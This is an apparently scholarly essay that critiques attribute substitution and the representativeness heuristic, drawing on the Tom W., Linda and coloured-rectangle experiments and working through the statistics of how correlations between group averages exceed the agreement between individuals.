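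Shah and Oppenheimer acknowledge that they do not explain why some cues are easier to access than others. Experiments can fill part of this gap. In one of theirs, people read conflicting stock recommendations from supposedly Turkish companies and seemed to give more weight to recommendations from companies whose names were easier to pronounce. The experimenters controlled how easy a cue was to process before anyone made a judgment. But researchers still cannot predict from this result whether, in the Linda problem, resemblance will come to mind before liking or ease of imagination.

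Shah and Oppenheimer also classified 42 heuristics by the kinds of effort each one saves, but they relied on other researchers' descriptions of the heuristics, not on measurements of effort. They even listed the warm glow heuristic as using fewer cues, although they had just questioned the evidence that it does. The classification is therefore a set of hypotheses, as they more or less acknowledge when they note that further research may change it.

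People may use simple rules because they are accurate, not because they save effort. Shah and Oppenheimer chose the weighted additive rule as their standard partly because earlier research had found it the most accurate of the common decision rules. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argued that using less information, computation and time can improve accuracy. For example, weights estimated from a small sample partly reflect chance, and a rule that ignores them avoids that error. The managers' nine-month rule for predicting which customers would return was more accurate than a statistical model at two of three companies. The rule still counts as a heuristic under Shah and Oppenheimer's definition, but managers might keep using it even if the model took no effort.

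The weighted additive rule is also the wrong standard for the Linda problem. People can get the right answer by noticing that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, without weighing any evidence about Linda. Someone who weighed every detail of the description and added up the results could still rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", because more of the details fit it. That person would have made the error without saving any effort compared with the full rule.

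Shah and Oppenheimer's framework makes attribute substitution more precise but cannot replace it. It requires researchers to specify which cues people ignore and why the remaining cue is easier to use. But it does not distinguish between using an easy cue as evidence and answering a different question. Suppose two people are asked to predict a student's grades from an essay. One reports how good the essay is, and the other uses regression to predict the grades from the essay's quality, which takes only one more multiplication. Both use the same single cue, but only the first person has substituted one attribute for another.

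## Whether the substituted attribute can be measured independently

Critics charged that Kahneman and Tversky chose a heuristic attribute to fit each error. Kahneman and Tversky answered that they could ask people about the attribute. In their 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, they wrote that representativeness "can be assessed experimentally; hence it need not be defined a priori". Psychologists study loudness and fairness in the same way, relying on what participants take the words to mean. If one group's judgments of similarity match another group's judgments of probability, researchers have evidence for the heuristic even without a theory of how people judge similarity.

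### Tom W. and the elicitation design

Kahneman and Frederick called this kind of test the heuristic elicitation design. One group judges the target attribute, another judges the proposed heuristic attribute, and researchers compare the answers. *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) provides the model case. It describes a graduate student, Tom W., as intelligent but not truly creative, with a need for order, a taste for corny puns and little sympathy for other people.

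A group of 65 people ranked nine fields by how similar Tom was to a typical graduate student in each. Another 69 people, who never saw the description of Tom, estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students were in each field. A third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The researchers told these students that a psychologist had written the description when Tom was in high school, using projective tests, in which people interpret ambiguous material such as inkblots. In the table, a rank of 1 means most similar or most likely.

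| Field | Estimated share of students | Average similarity rank | Average likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
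| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Likelihood had a correlation of 0.97 with similarity and −0.65 with the estimated base rates. The negative correlation means the students tended to consider Tom less likely to be in the larger fields. More than 95% of them thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, which had about three times as many students. Yet they had little faith in the evidence, estimating that predictions from projective tests would be right only 23% of the time. Such weak evidence should have left their rankings close to the base rates.

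The experiment is a strong test because Kahneman and Tversky wrote the description to make Tom resemble students in the smaller fields. If similarity and base rates had favoured the same fields, they could not have told from the rankings which of the two the students were using.

Gigerenzer dismissed the result because the students had no reason to think Tom had been picked at random. Kahneman and Tversky replied that he had overlooked a larger study in the same 1973 paper. They had given 105 people descriptions of five ninth-grade boys and said the boys had been picked at random from participants in an earlier study who were now graduate students. The correlations between likelihood and similarity ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. Those between likelihood and base rates ranged from −0.35 to 0.62, depending on whether the boy resembled students in a small field or a large one.

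The same people then ranked the fields for Don, knowing only that he had taken part in the earlier study and was now a graduate student. This time their rankings had a correlation of 0.74 with the base rates. People evidently knew the base rates and could use them, but mostly didn't when they had a description. This is evidence about which attribute people use, and gives some support to the claim that the attribute replaces other information.

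Kahneman's 2002 Nobel lecture reports an even higher correlation between similarity and probability for Linda, 0.99. This is less impressive than the result for Tom, because the correlation covers eight statements and six of them, such as that Linda is an elementary school teacher, don't bear on the conjunction rule. A sensible ranking by probability might agree with similarity on most of those six. The more useful comparison is that 85% of the similarity group and 89% of the probability group ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller.

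### What a high correlation leaves open

Gigerenzer accepted that researchers could start with ratings, but said they would eventually have to characterize what they were measuring "more sharply". Kahneman and Tversky used "representativeness" for the relation between a person and a stereotype, a sample and a population, and an act and an actor. Ratings provide a number in each case, but they do not establish that the numbers measure the same thing. The comparison with loudness is also of limited help, because researchers can relate ratings of loudness to the physical intensity of a sound but have no comparable measure of how much Linda resembles a bank teller.

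The ratings are therefore a better reply to the complaint that the explanation is post hoc than to the complaint that it is vague. A researcher can test representativeness in a new problem, but only after collecting new ratings for it.

A high correlation can also occur without substitution. Kahneman describes a study by Tversky and Derek Koehler in which people judged the home team's chance of winning each of 20 basketball games and later rated the strength of the teams. The correlation was 0.99, the same as for Linda. Kahneman accepts that people might reasonably interpret a question about the probable winner as one about the teams' relative strength. If so, they answered the question as they understood it.

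He thinks Linda is different because educated people are unlikely to have a concept of probability that coincides with similarity. This is plausible, but it is a separate argument from the correlation. Gigerenzer pointed out that the *Oxford English Dictionary* gives "plausible" as one meaning of "probable". Some students may have read the word that way, but this is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since most students still chose the conjunction when asked to bet.

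Kahneman and Tversky also assume that people use similarity to judge probability and not the reverse. Someone asked how similar Tom is to a typical computer science student might instead consider how likely he is to be one. But this would not by itself explain why the probability judgments ignored base rates. If people had taken base rates into account and reported the resulting probabilities as similarity, the large fields would have ranked higher on both lists.

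A common cause is harder to rule out. Kahneman and Ilana Ritov asked people about 37 public causes, and the average answers ranked the causes in much the same order whether the question was about importance, a donation, political support or moral satisfaction. Kahneman infers that an emotional reaction to each cause produced all four rankings, not that people substituted importance for the size of a donation. Similarly, some third impression, such as how readily people associate corny puns with programmers, might produce both the similarity ranking and the probability ranking for Tom.

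The similarity ratings might also stand in for a different attribute that gives the same order. One candidate is the probability of the description given the job, which people may confuse with the probability of the job given the description. Suppose that there are 10,000 bank tellers, of whom 1,000 are active feminists, and that ten of the tellers fit Linda's description, nine of them feminists. Then

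P(description | bank teller) = 10 / 10,000 = 0.1%

P(description | feminist bank teller) = 9 / 1,000 = 0.9%.

Someone who confused the two probabilities would favour the feminist bank teller without judging resemblance. Gigerenzer and David Murray interpreted representativeness in roughly this way in 1987, as a judgment of how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis.

Even asking people directly about similarity may not identify the attribute they substituted. In a 1974 experiment, Maya Bar-Hillel showed people three bar charts. Some judged whether the middle chart was more similar to the left or the right one, and others judged which of the populations shown in those two charts it was more likely to have come from. As she expected, both groups tended to favour the chart whose bars had the same height order as the middle one. In *The Similarity Heuristic*, Read and Grushka-Cockayne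 point out that people may have substituted the order of the bars, rather than overall similarity, for likelihood. Lines joining the bars made their order especially easy to see.

### Averages and individuals

The correlations for Tom and Linda compare group averages, but attribute substitution is supposed to happen in individual minds. Averaging can make weak agreement between individuals look nearly perfect. Suppose that each person's rating of an item is a shared value plus independent noise, and that the shared values and the noise both have variance *v*. The correlation between two people's ratings is

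*v* / (*v* + *v*) = 0.5.

Averaging over 100 people leaves the shared part unchanged but divides the variance of the noise by 100. The correlation between the averages of two such groups is therefore

*v* / (*v* + *v*/100) = 100/101 ≈ 0.99.

Something close to this happened with Tom W. Everyone who ranks nine fields without ties uses each number from 1 to 9 once, so the squared distances from the middle rank, 5, always add up to 60. To find the average correlation between one person's likelihood ranking and another's similarity ranking, take each field's two average ranks, subtract 5 from both and multiply the results. For computer science this gives (2.1 − 5) × (2.5 − 5) = 7.25. Adding up all nine products and dividing by 60 gives

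29.9 / 60 ≈ 0.50.

So a correlation of 0.97 between the groups corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.50 between individuals. By the same method, the average is about 0.49 between two people who both ranked likelihood and about 0.52 between two who both ranked similarity. On average, a student's likelihood ranking was about as close to someone else's similarity ranking as to another student's likelihood ranking. Kahneman is right that the two questions produced nearly the same shared pattern.

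But roughly half of the variation in each person's ranking was not shared, and the theory makes a prediction about that half too. Someone who thinks Tom is unusually similar to a law student should also think him unusually likely to study law. Researchers can't check this when different people answer the two questions. If the same people answer both, they may notice the connection and make their answers consistent. Kahneman and Tversky mention the compromise of asking the same people both questions at different times.

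### A test with coloured rectangles

Read and Grushka-Cockayne tested the similarity heuristic on 160 people at the London School of Economics. Each problem showed two populations of 100 coloured rectangles and a sample of 25 from one of them. The researchers generated 120 problems at random, so they did not select cases where similarity was misleading.

Half of the participants rated which population the sample was more similar to. The others guessed which population it came from, and half of them also knew that a die roll had given one population a 5/6 chance of supplying the sample. Averaging again raised the correlation. Two people's similarity ratings typically had a correlation between 0.71 and 0.79, while the averages of the two similarity groups had a correlation of 0.95.

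The average similarity ratings predicted 89% of guesses by people who did not know about the die and 86% of guesses by people who did. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because similarity was a good guide to the right answer. Always choosing the population with the higher average similarity rating would have been correct 92% of the time, compared with 97% for a perfect calculation, so someone who calculated perfectly would also have agreed with the similarity ratings on most problems.

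Read and Grushka-Cockayne paired one person's similarity rating with another person's guess on the same problem. The correlation was about 0.6, and it fell but stayed positive after they controlled for the correct answer, the odds set by the die, and the probability of the sample under each population. This supports the claim that similarity is the attribute people use. However, someone estimating the probabilities by eye might make the same mistakes as someone judging similarity by eye, and the controls would not remove those shared mistakes.

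The die tests whether people judged by similarity alone. People who knew about it chose the favoured population 76% of the time, compared with 71% for people who did not, so they took the odds into account but gave them too little weight. Kahneman could say that System 2 adjusted an intuitive answer, but it would then have adjusted badly. The die should matter most when a sample looks equally similar to both populations, but people relied on it no more in those cases than in others. Knowing about the die made them slightly more accurate when the sample came from the favoured population (90% against 87%) and less accurate when it did not (74% against 82%), which left overall accuracy at 86%.

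Response times fit the idea that people judged similarity in both tasks. Guesses took about as long as similarity ratings, and the problems that slowed people down in one task tended to slow them down in the other. But a sample midway between two populations would also slow down someone who was estimating probabilities. The experiment does not test whether people noticed any switch from probability to similarity.

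### Whether the switch goes unnoticed

There is less direct evidence that attribute substitution is a "silent process", as Kahneman calls it, than that people use similarity. In the study of the five boys, Kahneman and Tversky told some participants that predictions from such descriptions were correct 55% of the time, and told others 27%. The second group was less confident, giving its top choices an average probability of 0.56 compared with 0.70 in the first, but it relied on the descriptions just as much. Participants may not have noticed that they were judging similarity, or they may have knowingly used similarity as the best guide they had.

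In an earlier version of the paper, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) reported telling the psychology students that Tom was in fact training to teach children with disabilities, and asking them to explain how this fitted his personality. Only 24% mentioned that the description might be wrong, even though the students thought little of projective tests. Many of the others found an explanation in the description, such as Tom's deep moral sense. This is good evidence that people hold on to a first impression, but it does not show that they confused one question with another.

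A better method is to draw people's attention to the heuristic attribute and see whether their answers change. Kahneman cites Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore's finding that rainy weather normally affects how happy people say they are, but not if the researcher first asks about the weather. He also cites experiments in which Oppenheimer asked people how common various surnames were. Famous names such as Bush come to mind easily, so people relying on availability should overestimate how common they are, but people underestimated it. They seem to have realised that fame was making the names easy to recall and corrected too far. These experiments support Kahneman's claim that people adjust their answers when they notice what is influencing them. He acknowledges that they concern availability and not representativeness, which he thinks may be harder to tell apart from probability.

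The dating survey is hard to reconcile with the weather study. Asking about the weather first weakened its link to reported happiness, but asking about dating first strengthened its link. Kahneman says the weather question served as a warning about an irrelevant influence, while the dating question made an attribute accessible. Both explanations are reasonable, but a theory that allows both needs to predict which effect a new question will have. Perhaps a question acts as a warning only when people consider its subject irrelevant to happiness. Researchers could test this by having a separate group rate the relevance of each subject beforehand.

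If students consider dating relevant to happiness, though, they may have used it as evidence about their lives without switching questions. The correlation doesn't settle the matter. Kahneman says that the true figure must be higher than the observed 0.66 because measurement error weakens correlations, and researchers can estimate by how much. If each answer had a correlation of 0.8 with the same person's answer on a second occasion, the corrected figure would be

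0.66 / √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.825.

Even this would leave room for students to consider other parts of their lives.

### Measuring accessibility before the judgment

Response times can help researchers compare how accessible candidate attributes are, but they are less useful for showing that similarity is easier to judge than probability. If people asked about probability judge similarity instead, the two questions should take about the same time to answer, as happened in the experiment with rectangles.

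Priming gives researchers more control. Kahneman notes that mentioning a familiar social group makes people quicker to recognise traits in its stereotype. A researcher could mention a group, use a recognition task to confirm that the stereotype had become more accessible, and predict how priming would change new participants' probability rankings. The recognition task would measure accessibility without using the judgments the theory is supposed to explain.

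Some attributes are accessible enough for researchers to make predictions without collecting ratings. Kahneman observes that people who look at a set of lines immediately have an impression of their average length but must work out the total length. From this he predicts that people who substitute the average for the total will sometimes give a lower answer when the total has gone up. For example, five 10 cm lines total 50 cm and average 10 cm. Adding a 4 cm line raises the total to 54 cm but lowers the average to 9 cm. If people then gave a lower estimate of the total, that would be evidence both that they used the average and that it had replaced the total.

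Formal models can provide predictions for harder cases. Read and Grushka-Cockayne mention two formal definitions of similarity that Håkan Nilsson, Henrik Olsson and Peter Juslin discussed in 2005. One adapts an interpretation of representativeness from Kahneman and Frederick, and the other compares a new case with examples that a person remembers. A simpler model treats representativeness as the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Suppose that 60% of the balls in urn A and 40% of those in urn B are red, that a sample contains three red balls and two white ones, and that urn B was five times as likely to supply the sample. The sample is 1.5 times as probable under A, so the model predicts that people will choose A. But the correct odds are

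1.5 × 1/5 = 0.3 to 1 in favour of A,

which gives A a probability of only 23%.

Such a model meets Gigerenzer's demand for a precise prediction, but only people's similarity judgments can show whether it describes what they mean by similarity. The same would be true of a similarity score based on how words occur together in large collections of text. Researchers could calculate the score before anyone read about Linda. But words often occur together because the things they describe do, so the score might partly measure the frequency that similarity is supposed to replace. To separate the two, researchers would need cases like Tom W., in which the most similar fields are among the least common.
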